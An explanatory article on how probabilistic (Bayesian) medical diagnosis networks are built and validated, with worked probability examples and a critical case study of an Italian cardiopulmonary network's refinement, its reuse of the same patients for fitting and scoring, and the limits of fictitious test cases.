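# Validating a probabilistic medical diagnosis network before clinical use

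## What is a probabilistic diagnosis network, and what does validating one mean?

A probabilistic network, or Bayesian network, is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes (its parents). In a diagnosis network, some variables represent diseases and others represent findings, such as symptoms, signs and test results. A clinician enters one patient's findings, and the software computes how likely each disease is. In *Bayesian Networks for the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Diseases*, Polotskaya, Muñoz-Valencia and colleagues (2024) date Bayesian methods of diagnosis in the United States and Britain to the 1960s, and networks of this kind to the 1980s.

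After building a network, developers still have to show that clinicians can rely on it. The team behind one published network for acute heart and lung disease refined it until its scores and its answers on six invented patients satisfied the experts, but still called validation on real data mandatory. What such validation has to cover depends on what the network calculates.

### Arrows, tables and Bayes' rule

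An arrow from pneumonia to fever means that the chance of fever depends directly on whether the patient has pneumonia. Fever has a conditional probability table, which gives one chance of fever if pneumonia is present and another if it is absent. A missing arrow means there is no direct dependence. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2021), in *A comprehensive scoping review of Bayesian networks in healthcare*, use a chain from smoking to lung cancer to the X-ray result. No arrow goes directly from smoking to the X-ray, so smoking changes the expected X-ray result only through cancer. Once the user enters that the patient smokes, the probability of cancer rises from 6.4% to 10%, and that of a positive X-ray from 15.4% to 18.5%.

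Diagnosis runs the other way, from effect back to cause, and for that the network needs Bayes' rule:

P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) / P(finding)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the patients at a clinic have pneumonia (the prior probability), and that 70% of patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, 70 have pneumonia and a fever, and 90 have a fever without pneumonia. The probability that a patient with a fever has pneumonia (the posterior probability) is then 70 out of 160, or about 44%.

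We can add a second disease, heart failure, which also affects 10% of the patients, independently of pneumonia. We also add a second finding, breathlessness, which either disease can cause. The table for breathlessness needs four entries: 10% of patients with neither disease are breathless, 55% of those with pneumonia alone, 82% of those with heart failure alone, and 91% of those with both. For a patient who is breathless and feverish, we list the four possible combinations of the two diseases and multiply the prior probability of each combination by the probability of each finding given that combination.

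| Diseases present | Before any finding | After breathlessness | After fever as well | Share of the final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | × 0.10 = 0.0810 | × 0.10 = 0.00810 | 14.3% |
| Heart failure only | 0.09 | × 0.82 = 0.0738 | × 0.10 = 0.00738 | 13.1% |
| Pneumonia only | 0.09 | × 0.55 = 0.0495 | × 0.70 = 0.03465 | 61.3% |
| Both | 0.01 | × 0.91 = 0.0091 | × 0.70 = 0.00637 | 11.3% |

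Given only breathlessness, the probability of heart failure is 39% and that of pneumonia is 27%. Adding fever raises the probability of pneumonia to 73% and lowers that of heart failure to 24%, although no arrow connects heart failure to fever. If an X-ray then confirms pneumonia, only the last two rows still apply, and the probability of heart failure drops to 0.00637 out of 0.04102, or 16%. Pneumonia already accounts for the breathlessness, so there is less reason to suspect a second cause, an effect called "explaining away". The probability of heart failure stays above its prior 10% because a patient with both diseases is more likely to be breathless than one with pneumonia alone. If the X-ray had ruled out pneumonia, the probability of heart failure would have risen to 48%.

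*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (2013) compares this kind of network, in which diseases affect each other's probabilities, with a simpler scheme that updates each disease separately. In the example, the simpler scheme would leave heart failure at 39% whatever the X-ray showed.

The table for a finding doubles in size with each added cause, so two possible causes need four entries and ten need 1,024. Most large diagnosis networks avoid this with an assumption called the noisy-OR, in which each disease has its own chance of producing the finding and a "leak" probability covers every cause outside the network. The finding is absent only if all of these causes fail to produce it. The breathlessness figures above come from such a rule, with 80% for heart failure, 50% for pneumonia and a leak of 10%. With both diseases present, the chance of breathlessness is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9), or 91%. Hennekam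 (2025) explains in *PROMEDAS*, a thesis on a Dutch emergency-department network still in development, that a finding with *n* possible causes then needs *n* + 1 numbers instead of 2ⁿ. Network builders have little choice but to make such an assumption, because the medical literature seldom describes how several diseases act together on one symptom.

The independence assumptions that keep a network small can be wrong. *A System for Automated General Medical Diagnosis using Bayesian Networks* (Zagorecki, Orzechowski and Hołownia, 2013) describes a network of over 150 diseases that treats all of them as independent before any symptom is entered. The paper calls this assumption "obviously incorrect" because some diseases often occur together. The worked example makes the same assumption, since its 1% of patients with both diseases is 10% of 10%. If heart failure makes pneumonia more likely, the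 true share is higher, and confirming pneumonia should lower the probability of heart failure by less than the network calculates.

### Where the arrows and the numbers come from

Developers can learn the structure and the probabilities from patient records, take them from the literature, or obtain them from experts' judgement, which is called elicitation. Many combine these sources. Kyrimi and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that 96 took the probabilities purely from data and only six took them purely from knowledge, mostly clinicians'. Developers used knowledge more often for the structure. In 44 networks, the arrows came at least partly from experts or other prior knowledge, and for 29 of those the authors did not explain how they had elicited them. Only seven papers included all the probabilities, so outsiders could rarely check a network entry by entry.

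Experts may have to estimate a network's probabilities when hospital records cover too few patients. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a network built to help choose treatment for cancer of the oesophagus at a Dutch cancer hospital, which treats about a hundred such patients a year. The part describing the tumour and its spread had 40 variables and needed about a thousand probabilities, 80 of them for the result of a single ultrasound examination. With so few patients, many of the combinations of findings would have hardly any cases from which to estimate a probability. The team judged its patient records too few for this purpose and kept them for evaluation. A thorough literature search also yielded almost nothing usable, so the team relied on two oncologists for the estimates.

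The two oncologists and the researchers needed about two years of regular interviews to agree on the network's structure. The standard ways of asking for the numbers then failed. The doctors struggled with mathematical notation, could not picture a hundred patients with the same rare combination of features, and found imaginary lotteries slow and sometimes unethical to contemplate. The researchers then gave them a sentence describing the patient beside a scale marked with numbers and words, and the doctors supplied 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. Earlier tests had placed "improbable" at around 15%, but these two doctors read it as 5% or less, because oncologists say "improbable" to patients to avoid saying "impossible". Van der Gaag and colleagues treated the results as first drafts for refinement, which means changing a network's structure or probabilities after seeing how it performs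 and then testing it again.

Imprecise probabilities may harm diagnosis less than one would expect. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (2013) added random noise to the probabilities in three networks for liver and bile diseases, then measured the average probability each network gave to the correct diagnosis over many test cases. The noise had little effect on this average. But random errors can cancel, because some raise probabilities and others lower them. A specialist who sees only severe cases may misjudge in the same direction every time, and those errors do not cancel. A good average for the correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee that about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the disease.

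### Four questions behind the word "validated"

A developer who calls a network validated may have answered any of four questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence of a good answer to the others.

Developers can check whether the software computes the network correctly without testing it on patients. They can work a small network by hand, as above, and compare the result with the software's output. For large networks, exact calculation can take too long, so developers use shortcuts, which can change the answer. Zagorecki and colleagues wanted a reply within one second from a network with over 600 symptoms, so they split it into several smaller networks. They tried to keep diseases with shared symptoms together, but acknowledged that any split discards dependencies between the parts. If pneumonia and heart failure were in different parts, the probability of heart failure would stay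 at 39% after the X-ray, even if every number in the tables were right.

Testing whether the network predicts correctly requires patients and a reference standard, which is the procedure for deciding which disease each patient is taken to have had. The reference standard may be an autopsy or a panel of reviewers, but often it is just the diagnosis in the record. Hennekam shows why the choice matters, using a systematic review that found a misdiagnosis rate of 5.7% in emergency visits. If recorded diagnoses contain errors at that rate, a network that is always right would score only 94.3%, and a network could get a perfect score only by reproducing the clinicians' mistakes.

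Predictions can be judged against a reference standard in two ways. Discrimination is how well they rank patients with a disease above patients without it, which the concordance index measures. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A network can rank patients well and still classify many of them wrongly. *Analysis of survival-related factors in patients with endometrial cancer* tested a survival network on 104 patients from the research team's own hospital. The network scored 0.849 for ranking, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but classified only 68% of the patients correctly. It predicted that 57 patients would die within five years, and 33 of them lived longer. These were its only errors. The ranking score alone would not have revealed them, though a better cut-off might have prevented many of them, and 104 patients is a small sample.

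A network's measured performance also depends on which patients it is tested on. Apparent performance is measured on the same patients that developers used to build or refine the network. It overstates how well the network works because the network has already been fitted to those patients' peculiarities. Kyrimi and colleagues consider internal validation the minimum, in which developers repeatedly resample their own data to estimate how much of the performance would carry over to similar patients. They consider testing a network on selected cases or scenarios useful but insufficient.

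External validation tests whether an unchanged network predicts correctly in patients from other places or times than those it was built on. *Bayesian networks in healthcare* (Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper on the barriers to adoption, distinguishes tests in a different period at the same hospital, tests in other hospitals or countries, and tests in a demographically different population. If the network in the worked example were moved to a clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia instead of 10%, and nothing else changed, the correct probability of pneumonia for the breathless, feverish patient would be 33%, but the network would still report 73%.

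An external test can use old records, which contain only what someone recorded at the time. A prospective evaluation is a study planned in advance that enrols patients and records findings as care happens. It can take place at the hospital where the network was developed or elsewhere, so a study can be either external or prospective without being both.

Only an impact study can show whether using the network helps patients. It examines whether decisions or patient outcomes change when clinicians have the system. Even an accurate system may not help, because clinicians may not consult it, may apply it wrongly, or may overrule it, as Kyrimi and colleagues point out. They add that doctors will not use a system that rarely changes their minds, however accurate it is.

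### How many networks get that far

The scoping review by Kyrimi and colleagues began with 3,810 papers and kept 123, published between 2012 and 2018, that described a genuine network for a medical use. Of these, 94 reported accuracy by an accepted method, six tested the network on data it was not trained on, and three included a small study of whether the network could change clinical decisions. None reported a trial of the network's actual effect, and the reviewers found no sign that any of the networks was in clinical use.

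That last figure is uncertain. The reviewers say that a company may run a network without publishing the fact, and they name the British firm Babylon as a possible case. A network that outsiders tested in a later paper could also look untested in the original one. Use is also weak evidence of merit. The system of Zagorecki and colleagues delivered more than 97,000 diagnoses to the Polish public in a little over two months, which shows demand but not how many of the diagnoses were right. Gaps in the search are less likely to explain the steep fall from 94 papers to six, since both counts come from the same papers.

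The companion paper suggests that missing evidence is part of the reason for poor adoption. Kyrimi and colleagues reviewed 116 of the papers, which described 111 systems, and sorted the obstacles into six groups. Three were a lack of evidence of acceptable predictive performance, of performance in other populations, and of clinical impact. The others were inadequate data, a lack of clinical credibility, and clinicians' resistance to new technology.

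Research has not slowed since. Polotskaya and colleagues found 54 articles on the development of such networks in PubMed for 2023, and over 90 in Web of Science. Their review included 60 papers and reached a favorable conclusion about accuracy, but it did not report how many networks are in clinical use. It also excluded eight studies that reported no measure of accuracy, so it cannot be used to estimate how often developers omit one.

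Other kinds of clinical prediction model are also seldom externally validated. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* estimates that close to 250,000 articles had presented new models by 2024. It also cites a sample of 127 models developed before 2010, which had a 16% chance of being externally validated within five years.

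## How was one such network built, refined and declared finished?

The network for acute heart and lung disease began as an extension of BayPAD, an earlier network for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Most heart and lung diseases share at least one symptom with an embolism, so a doctor who suspects a clot must consider many other diagnoses. In *A probabilistic network for the diagnosis of acute cardiopulmonary diseases*, Magrini, Luciani and Stefanini (2016) aimed to cover those as well. Magrini and Stefanini worked in the statistics department of the University of Florence, and Luciani at the Mario Negri Institute for pharmacological research in Milan. Doctors from several specialties supplied the medical knowledge.

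The doctors drew the graph and then estimated the probabilities, and the team updated those estimates with hospital records. The team repeated these three steps during refinement.

### Drawing the graph

Doctors rarely learn to draw causal graphs, and they find it hard to decide whether one thing causes another directly before they have listed everything that might lie in between. Luciani and Stefanini (2012) designed a computerised interview to guide them, described in *Automated interviews on clinical case reports to elicit directed acyclic graphs*. Magrini and colleagues kept the scheme behind the interview but did not use the interview itself, because it builds a graph for one patient at a time. The scheme sorts medical variables into eight groups, including risk factors, diseases, disturbed body functions and symptoms, and fixes which way arrows may run between groups. Within a group,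 the doctors could draw any arrow that did not complete a loop.

The finished graph had 262 variables and 574 arrows. Some of the variables are intermediate steps between diseases and findings. For example, pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) has an arrow to "pulmonary shunt", in which blood passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen. The shunt has arrows to breathlessness and to the oxygen level in the blood. Emergency doctors do not normally record a shunt, but including it lets the graph follow the reasoning in a textbook.

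Magrini and colleagues report that the network can diagnose 63 diseases, 38 acute and 25 chronic, from up to 167 findings. These totals probably overstate its scope slightly. The 63 matches the sum of the 38 variables under "pathology" and the 25 under "epidemiology" in the scheme, and the same 25 count again towards the 167 findings. But the epidemiology group includes age, gender, compression stockings, inhaled oxygen and three kinds of medication, which are not diseases. If the team counted this way, only 18 of the 25 are chronic diseases.

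### Turning judgement into numbers

Some variables in this graph have many causes. The state of the patient's autonomic nervous system, which speeds up or slows down the heart, has nine. Even if each cause could only be present or absent, a full probability table would need 512 rows, and no doctor could fill them in.

The team therefore asked only about patients with at most one abnormal cause. For each effect, the doctors estimated how likely it was when every cause was normal, and then when only one cause was abnormal. For the nervous system, this takes 15 rows, because some causes have several degrees of severity. A formula called logistic regression then fills in all the combinations. It assumes that each cause multiplies the odds of the effect by a fixed factor, whatever other causes are present.

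This is a different assumption from the noisy-OR, and it can give a different answer. In the earlier example, the odds of breathlessness were 1 to 9 with neither disease. Pneumonia alone multiplied them by 11, and heart failure alone by 41. With both diseases, logistic regression gives:

odds of breathlessness = 1/9 × 11 × 41 ≈ 50

That is a probability of 98%, compared with 91% under the noisy-OR. Neither figure comes from observing patients who have both diseases.

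Measurements such as heart rate needed different treatment. Most builders of medical networks divide them into categories, which multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate. Magrini and colleagues instead put each measurement on a common scale with three equal parts, for values that are too low, normal and too high. A doctor could then say how far into the high range a given disease would push the heart rate, without thinking in beats per minute. With these methods, the whole network needed only 959 parameters, the adjustable numbers the software uses to calculate every probability.

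The doctors also had to give each estimate a weight, expressed as a number of patients. If the estimate came from a study, the weight was the size of the study. If there was no study, it was the number of cases they had seen themselves, which they deliberately set well below the size of a typical study. For example, they put the chance of a normal rate at 65% for a patient with no cause for an abnormal heart rhythm, and gave this estimate a weight of six patients. With so little weight, the estimate was imprecise, and the range that should contain the true value with 95% probability ran from 26% to 94%.

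If the doctors judged something impossible, the team set its probability to practically zero, and no number of patient records could then raise it. In the published example, the doctors' figures make moderate tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) impossible in a patient with neither of the two listed causes, but give severe tachycardia an 18% chance. A doctor is unlikely to believe both, so this may be an error in the elicitation or the printing. The patient records lowered the 18% to 4% but left the zero unchanged.

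### Updating the numbers on 722 patients

The records came from a study of patients admitted through the emergency departments of six Italian hospitals in the first half of 2007. In *Differential diagnosis of pulmonary embolism in outpatients with non-specific cardiopulmonary symptoms*, Squizzato, Luciani and colleagues (2011) sampled 800 of 17,497 admission records. They drew the sample in blocks by age, gender and symptoms, with an extra block for three rare and dangerous diseases, so that unusual patients would be represented. Removing trauma patients left 750. Magrini and colleagues removed another 28, mostly because the acute illness did not come from the heart or lungs, leaving 722.

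Sampling in blocks raised the share of patients with a pulmonary embolism to 9% (68 of 722). Squizzato and colleagues weighted their results to correct for this and estimated the true share at about 4% of patients with such symptoms. Magrini and colleagues describe no such weighting. Unless the doctors' estimates compensated, the network's baseline probability of embolism may be about twice as high as it should be.

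The team used Markov chain Monte Carlo simulation to combine the doctors' estimates with the records. The computer draws thousands of sets of values for the 959 parameters. The better a set fits both the doctors' beliefs and the records, the more often it comes up, so the spread of the draws shows how plausible different values of each parameter are. The simulation ran for 55,000 rounds. The team discarded the first 30,000, which still depended on the starting point, and kept every fifth round of the rest.

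The same simulation filled in values the hospitals had not recorded, treating each one as another unknown and sampling it along with the parameters. Of the 262 variables, 66 had no recorded value for any patient. The data can inform the parameters attached to those variables only indirectly, through neighbouring variables in the graph.

A simulation of this size may also stop before it has settled. Magrini and colleagues ran three standard tests for this on each parameter. More than 90% of the parameters passed at least two, but slightly over half failed at least one. Some of the estimates that failed a test might have changed if the simulation had run longer, though they aren't necessarily wrong.

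### Where the doctors and the records disagreed

Using two sources of information makes it possible to check one against the other. Magrini (2014), in *A Bayesian network for the diagnosis of cardiopulmonary diseases*, a thesis on an earlier stage of the work, argued that a network built only from experts or only from data offers no such check. The 2016 paper turns the idea into a number, the D-statistic. For each parameter, the team took the range in which the doctors had been 95% sure the true value lay, and counted how many of the simulation's draws fell inside it:

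D = draws inside the doctors' 95% range / all draws

If the records add no information, about 95% of the draws stay inside the range and D is about 0.95. D rises towards 1 if the records agree with the doctors and narrow the range, and falls towards 0 if they contradict the doctors. After the last round of refinement, the parameters divided as follows.

| D-statistic | Number of parameters | What it usually means |
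|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 55 | The records contradict the doctors |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 77 | Most draws fall outside the doctors' range |
| 0.5 to 0.925 | 151 | Partial disagreement |
| 0.925 to 0.975 | 192 | The records have hardly changed the doctors' belief |
| Above 0.975 | 484 | The records fall within the doctors' range and narrow it |

About half of the parameters are in the last row, but this is only weak evidence that the doctors' best guesses were good, because a doctor who gives a very wide range is hard to contradict. The estimate for severe tachycardia fell from 18% to 4%, yet D for that parameter must be close to 1, because the doctors' range ran from below 1% to 54%. A high D therefore shows only that the records were consistent with the doctors' range. The 192 parameters in the second-to-last row still rest almost entirely on the doctors' judgement.

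The low values deserve more attention, as one of the paper's own examples shows. On a heart-rate scale from 0 to 1, where the middle third is normal, the doctors placed the average for patients with bradycardia (an abnormally slow heartbeat) at 0.17, well inside the slow third. The update moved that average to 0.78, inside the fast third, which taken literally means that patients with a slow heartbeat have a fast one on average. The updated range of plausible values no longer overlapped with the doctors' range.

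The same reversal happened to two nervous-system states that slow the heart. The records contain no patient in either state and only about 12 with bradycardia, while 71% of patients had a fast heart rate. The simulation may have assigned these labels to patients with a fast heart rate whose true state was not recorded. The figures may also be a misprint. Magrini and colleagues do not comment on them, and it is unclear whether they belong to the final network or to an earlier round.

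### The refinement loop and its stopping rule

Before testing the network, the team simplified it. They moved it into GeNIe, a program for running such networks, which meant cutting each continuous measurement into five categories after all. The network then treated all oxygen levels within a category as the same. The team also replaced the spread of draws for each parameter with its average. For example, the probability that dehydration alone causes moderate tachycardia plausibly ranged from 23% to 83%, but the tested version used the average, 55%. A clinician using this version would get a single probability for each disease, with no sign of how uncertain the numbers behind it were. The scores and the answers on invented patients came from this simplified version.

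To test the network, the team then used the 722 patients to calculate the concordance index for the nine acute diseases with enough recorded cases. The team also entered six fictitious cases written by Luciani and looked at the resulting diagnoses. The medical experts judged both sets of results. If they were satisfied, the work was finished. If not, they searched the graph for conflicts with medical knowledge, starting with the parameters whose D was below 0.01. After they had repaired the graph, the team repeated the elicitation and the simulation and tested the network again.

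A low D can expose a fault in the graph. Suppose the doctors had forgotten the arrow from right heart failure to swollen legs. Many patients with heart failure in the records have swollen legs, and without the arrow the network could account for the swelling only through other causes or chance. The simulation would raise the probability of swollen legs in a patient with no listed cause far above the doctors' estimate, and D for that parameter would fall almost to zero. A doctor who looked at that parameter would soon see which arrow was missing. Magrini and colleagues found that poor diagnoses and very low values of D often occurred together, which made the faults easier to find.

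However, a low D is not enough to tell whether the graph, the estimate or the records are at fault. The check also gets weaker with repetition, because by the second round the doctors know where their estimates clashed with the records and may shift the new ones toward the records, even without meaning to. Some of the agreement in the final table may come from this.

Refinement stopped when the experts were satisfied. Magrini and colleagues do not specify a score that would have been good enough or report how many rounds it took. The rule did not require the clashes to disappear, since 55 parameters were still below 0.01 at the end. The peer-reviewed version in the *Biometrical Journal*, Magrini, Luciani and Stefanini (2018), describes the same rule.

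The experts' verdict is useful because a network that gives absurd answers to simple cases is not ready. But the team held no patients back for testing. It used the same 722 people to set the parameters, score the network and decide whether it needed another repair. The scores therefore measure apparent performance, which is performance on the data used to build the network. Each round of refinement could raise them by fitting the network more closely to these patients without improving its diagnosis of new ones.

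The simulation may not have used the diagnoses of heart attack and pulmonary embolism, which might lessen this concern. The paper's appendix lists both as unrecorded for every patient, while the table of scored diseases has a verdict on both for all 722. But the simulation did use the same patients' symptoms and test results, and the experts saw the scores each time they decided whether to continue.

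Squizzato and colleagues report that a single investigator, DL (evidently Luciani), reviewed the diagnosis of every patient in the sample. Luciani also helped to develop the network and wrote the fictitious cases. A mistaken idea about how a disease presents could therefore have entered the network, the diagnoses used to score it and the fictitious cases, and the tests would not have exposed it.

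Magrini and colleagues call empirical validation of the network's diagnostic performance "a mandatory objective" before anyone uses it to support decisions, and they planned to evaluate it on prospectively collected data. Squizzato and colleagues had gathered the Italian records both to develop and to validate a diagnostic system, but all 722 patients were used for development, which left none for validation.

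### The 2021 successor

*Finding the needle by modelling the haystack* (Luciani, Magrini and colleagues, 2021) describes a later, larger network covering 129 heart and lung disorders and 235 signs, symptoms and test results. The method was similar, in that experts supplied the graph and a simulation updated the estimates. This time, though, the researchers estimated the parameters from 282 cases and tested the network on 284 cases from other patients. They also changed the stopping rule, refining the graph until the changes agreed with published evidence.

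On the test cases, the network scored 0.91 on the M-index (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.95), which extends the concordance index to several diseases by averaging over pairs of them. The score covers 20 diagnoses, and the 284 cases average only about 14 patients per diagnosis. Luciani and colleagues also checked calibration, which the 2016 paper had not done, and found it adequate for the six disorders most common among the test cases. The accuracy of the probabilities for the other 123 disorders remains unknown.

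The new network also had less data, with 282 patients from which to estimate 1,417 parameters. That is about five parameters per patient, compared with 1.3 in the earlier network. Unsurprisingly, a third of the parameters stayed at the values the experts had given them.

The value of the test result depends on whether the test cases were kept out of the refinement. Luciani and colleagues state that they used these cases to measure how much the predictions had improved after refinement, which suggests a check at the end. But they also state that the calibration analysis "oriented the refinement" of the causal assumptions, and it is unclear from the abstract which cases that analysis used. If it used only the building cases, the score of 0.91 is a fair estimate for similar patients. If it used the test cases, the graph had already been adjusted to them, and the score is partly apparent performance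 again.

Either way, the test used cases already on file. No prospective evaluation of either network appears to have been published since.

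## What can fictitious patient cases show?

Luciani wrote six fictitious cases for the cardiopulmonary network. For each one, Magrini and colleagues report the network's probabilities for nine diseases and comment briefly, but they don't state the correct diagnosis.

| Case | Patient | Highest probabilities | The authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man of 73 with chronic lung disease, fever, breathlessness, a new irregular heartbeat and a dense patch on the X-ray | Acute atrial fibrillation 1.00, bronchitis flare-up 0.93, pneumonia 0.62 | Pneumonia is the most likely hypothesis, probably with a flare-up |
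| 2 | Woman of 45, a smoker on the pill, with chest pain, breathlessness and a positive clotting test | Pulmonary embolism 0.41, angina without infarction 0.36 | Embolism is most likely, a coronary event possible |
| 3 | Man of 67 with oppressive chest pain and a blood test suggesting heart damage | Angina without infarction 0.90, infarction 0.86 | A heart attack, with embolism (0.01) as a reminder of rarer conditions |
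| 4 | Man of 63 with diabetes who collapsed, with a positive clotting test and right-sided changes on the heart tracing | Pulmonary embolism 0.21, angina without infarction 0.03 | "Correctly oriented" towards embolism |
| 5 | Man of 50 with fever, mild cough, confusion and low oxygen | Pulmonary oedema 0.74, heart failure 0.67, bronchitis flare-up 0.38, pneumonia 0.30 | Oedema from heart failure is likely, but pneumonia cannot be dismissed |
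| 6 | Woman of 85 with heart disease, atrial fibrillation and sudden breathlessness | Acute atrial fibrillation 1.00, pulmonary oedema 0.51, heart failure 0.49 | Heart failure is "by far" the most likely explanation |

Some of these interpretations are more favorable to the network than its probabilities justify. In Case 1, the network gives a bronchitis flare-up a much higher probability than pneumonia, which the authors call most likely. In Case 6, "by far" describes a diagnosis with a probability of 49%. The same patient has a history of atrial fibrillation, yet the network assigns complete certainty to the acute form.

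In Case 4, the network gives embolism a probability of 0.21, which makes it unlikely by the network's estimate. This is the highest of the nine probabilities printed in the paper, but the paper omits those for many other conditions the network covers, including ordinary fainting. A doctor might still order a scan at 21%, so the answer could be useful. But the case cannot show whether the right figure is 21%, 10% or 60%. Finding out would require following many similar patients and counting the embolisms.

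The two leading answers in Case 3, infarction (a heart attack) and "angina without infarction", cannot both be true as named. Their probabilities should therefore add up to no more than 1, but they are 0.90 and 0.86. The most likely explanation is a wrong label. The paper's list of variables has no "angina without infarction", only a broader "acute coronary event" with an arrow to infarction. Doctors had judged that variable in 264 patients, the same total that the paper gives for "angina without infarction", and the comment on Case 2 mentions "an acute coronary event". If the row reports the broader variable, the two probabilities are compatible. Case 6 then looks odd, because infarction (0.18) is more probable than the coronary event that normally causes it (0.13).

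Case 5 is the most worrying. Fever, cough, confusion and a raised white cell count would make many doctors think of pneumonia first, but the network gives heart failure more than twice the probability of pneumonia. The authors explain this result partly by "the shortness of breath", which the case description does not mention. Either someone entered breathlessness and the output is for a different patient from the one described, or nobody did and the explanation is wrong. If an outside doctor had written down "pneumonia" as the expected diagnosis beforehand, this case would have counted as a failure.

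### How much do six passes prove?

Suppose that all six answers were right, and that the cases were a random sample of the patients the network will meet. A network with a true error rate *e* would pass all six with probability (1 − *e*)⁶. This probability falls to 5% at

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

Passing all six cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 39%, using the usual one-sided 95% confidence limit. A network that is wrong about a quarter of its patients would pass all six 18% of the time.

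Refining the network weakens the evidence further, because each new version gets another chance to pass. If five versions of that poor network each had an independent 18% chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 62%. Five is only an illustration, since the real number of rounds is unknown. Real revisions are also not independent, because developers aim them at the cases that failed, and this makes a pass even more likely.

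A good network that is wrong about 5% of patients passes all six cases at the first attempt 74% of the time, about four times as often as the poor network, so a first-time pass is moderate evidence of quality. With five attempts, the good network almost always passes, but the poor one passes 62% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.6. If the developers keep trying until they succeed, both networks pass, so a pass is no evidence of quality.

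A case that has guided a repair can therefore no longer test the network. Suppose an early version had given the embolism in Case 4 a probability of only 5%. The experts might have found a missing arrow, and adding it would have improved the answers for every similar patient. Or they might have raised one probability just enough to correct the answer for this patient and made the answers worse for others. Both repaired versions would pass Case 4, so the experts would need a case that played no part in the repair to distinguish them.

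Developers can get round this by having outsiders write a second set of cases and keeping it sealed until the network is final. The set would have to be large, because the network would need to answer 59 new cases without a mistake to rule out an error rate above 5%. Published studies of symptom checkers, the apps and websites that suggest diagnoses or advise people where to seek care, have used between 3 and 400 cases, according to *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* (2023). That study used only 24 for each of three conditions, because typical presentations of one disease soon start to repeat and extra cases then provide little new evidence.

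### Finding faults

Invented cases are much better at exposing faults than at showing that there are none. A single absurd answer proves that something is wrong, whether or not the case is typical. For example, anyone who reads the output for Case 3 can see that the 1.75 is a contradiction, but a concordance index calculated separately for each disease would not reveal it. Developers can also rerun a fixed set of cases in minutes after every change, to check that fixing one part of the graph has not broken another.

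Fictitious cases also let evaluators change one detail at a time, whereas real records rarely contain two patients who differ in only one respect. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) mostly criticise conventional vignettes but recommend them for this purpose, for example to test whether a system still solves a case after someone adds an unrelated symptom.

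Invented patients are also useful for testing a network on rare and dangerous diseases. The 722 Italian records include five patients with confirmed sepsis, two with an infected heart valve and one with pancreatitis, too few to measure how well the network detects any of these diseases. An invented patient would at least show whether the network lists the disease as a possible diagnosis. But the diagnoses discussed in the six cases all come from the nine diseases for which the records already supplied a score. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) uses a better source of difficult cases, official reports of patients who came to harm after the urgency of their condition was misjudged. Its vignettes change the clinical summaries as little as possible.

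A modest set of cases can uncover a lot about a network. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* (Hill, Joyner and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a network built from the judgement of clinical experts to detect serious causes of back pain, such as cancer, infection and cauda equina syndrome, in which something compresses the nerves at the base of the spine. The team checked it in three ways. Five spinal specialists who had not helped to build it reviewed the graph. The team compared the graph with the warning signs and risk factors in published guidance. Finally, they entered 19 cases, 16 of them from an international framework on spinal warning signs, and prepared 51 variations, such as the same patient with one more symptom. The last column below gives the ranking score for the cases, where 0.5 is chance.

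| Condition | Specialists' agreement with the graph (1 is full) | Published factors linked to the condition | Ranking score on cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome | 0.85 | 5 of 7 | 0.96 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 4 of 6 | 0.96 |
| Inflammatory disease | 0.91 | 4 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 0.34 | 2 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Infection | 0.86 | 7 of 9 | 0.60 |
| Nerve root condition | 0.93 | 1 of 7 | 0.59 |

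The specialists noticed that the graph linked fractures to bladder and bowel problems but not to severe pain. They missed the problem with the nerve root condition, although the graph included only one of its seven published factors. Only the fictitious cases revealed the problem with infection, which both the specialists' review and the comparison with the literature had missed. Hill and colleagues suggest that the signs of infection resemble those of other conditions and its risk factors are rare, a difficulty that a reader of the graph could easily overlook.

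The high scores are less trustworthy than the low ones. The perfect score for inflammatory disease is based on very few cases, as Hill and colleagues acknowledge. For cauda equina syndrome and cancer, the cases came from the same framework as the list of published factors, so the two checks are not independent. But the team reported the poor scores unchanged and listed the parts that needed more work, instead of adjusting the network until it did well on every case.

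### Who decides the right answer?

An invented patient has no autopsy or later scan to confirm the diagnosis. The case writer or a panel decides the correct diagnosis, and the validation result can depend heavily on how they decide it.

Cruz, Martins and colleagues (2014), in *A Validation of an Intelligent Decision-Making Support System*, tested a network for five nutritional problems that can follow weight-loss surgery. Two nutritionists wrote 15 cases, and experts diagnosed them. The team compared these diagnoses with the network's answers, then used the comparison to revise both the diagnoses and the cases. Four experts diagnosed the revised cases and settled their disagreements by consensus, and the agreed diagnoses became the reference standard. It is unclear whether these were the same experts who diagnosed the original cases. If they were, they already knew how the network's answers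 differed from their own.

The paper reports that the network agreed with the consensus in 60 out of 60 answers, while individual experts agreed with it 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the deficiency. But the network could give only 15 answers per deficiency, one for each case, and the 60 seems to come from four experts answering 15 cases each. The paper also reports that the network detected each problem in exactly 95.0% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in exactly 95.0% of those who didn't. Full agreement would make both figures 100%, and no fraction of 15 or fewer cases equals 95%. Even 15 correct answers out of 15 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. Cruz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the use of such networks "is indicated in health care".

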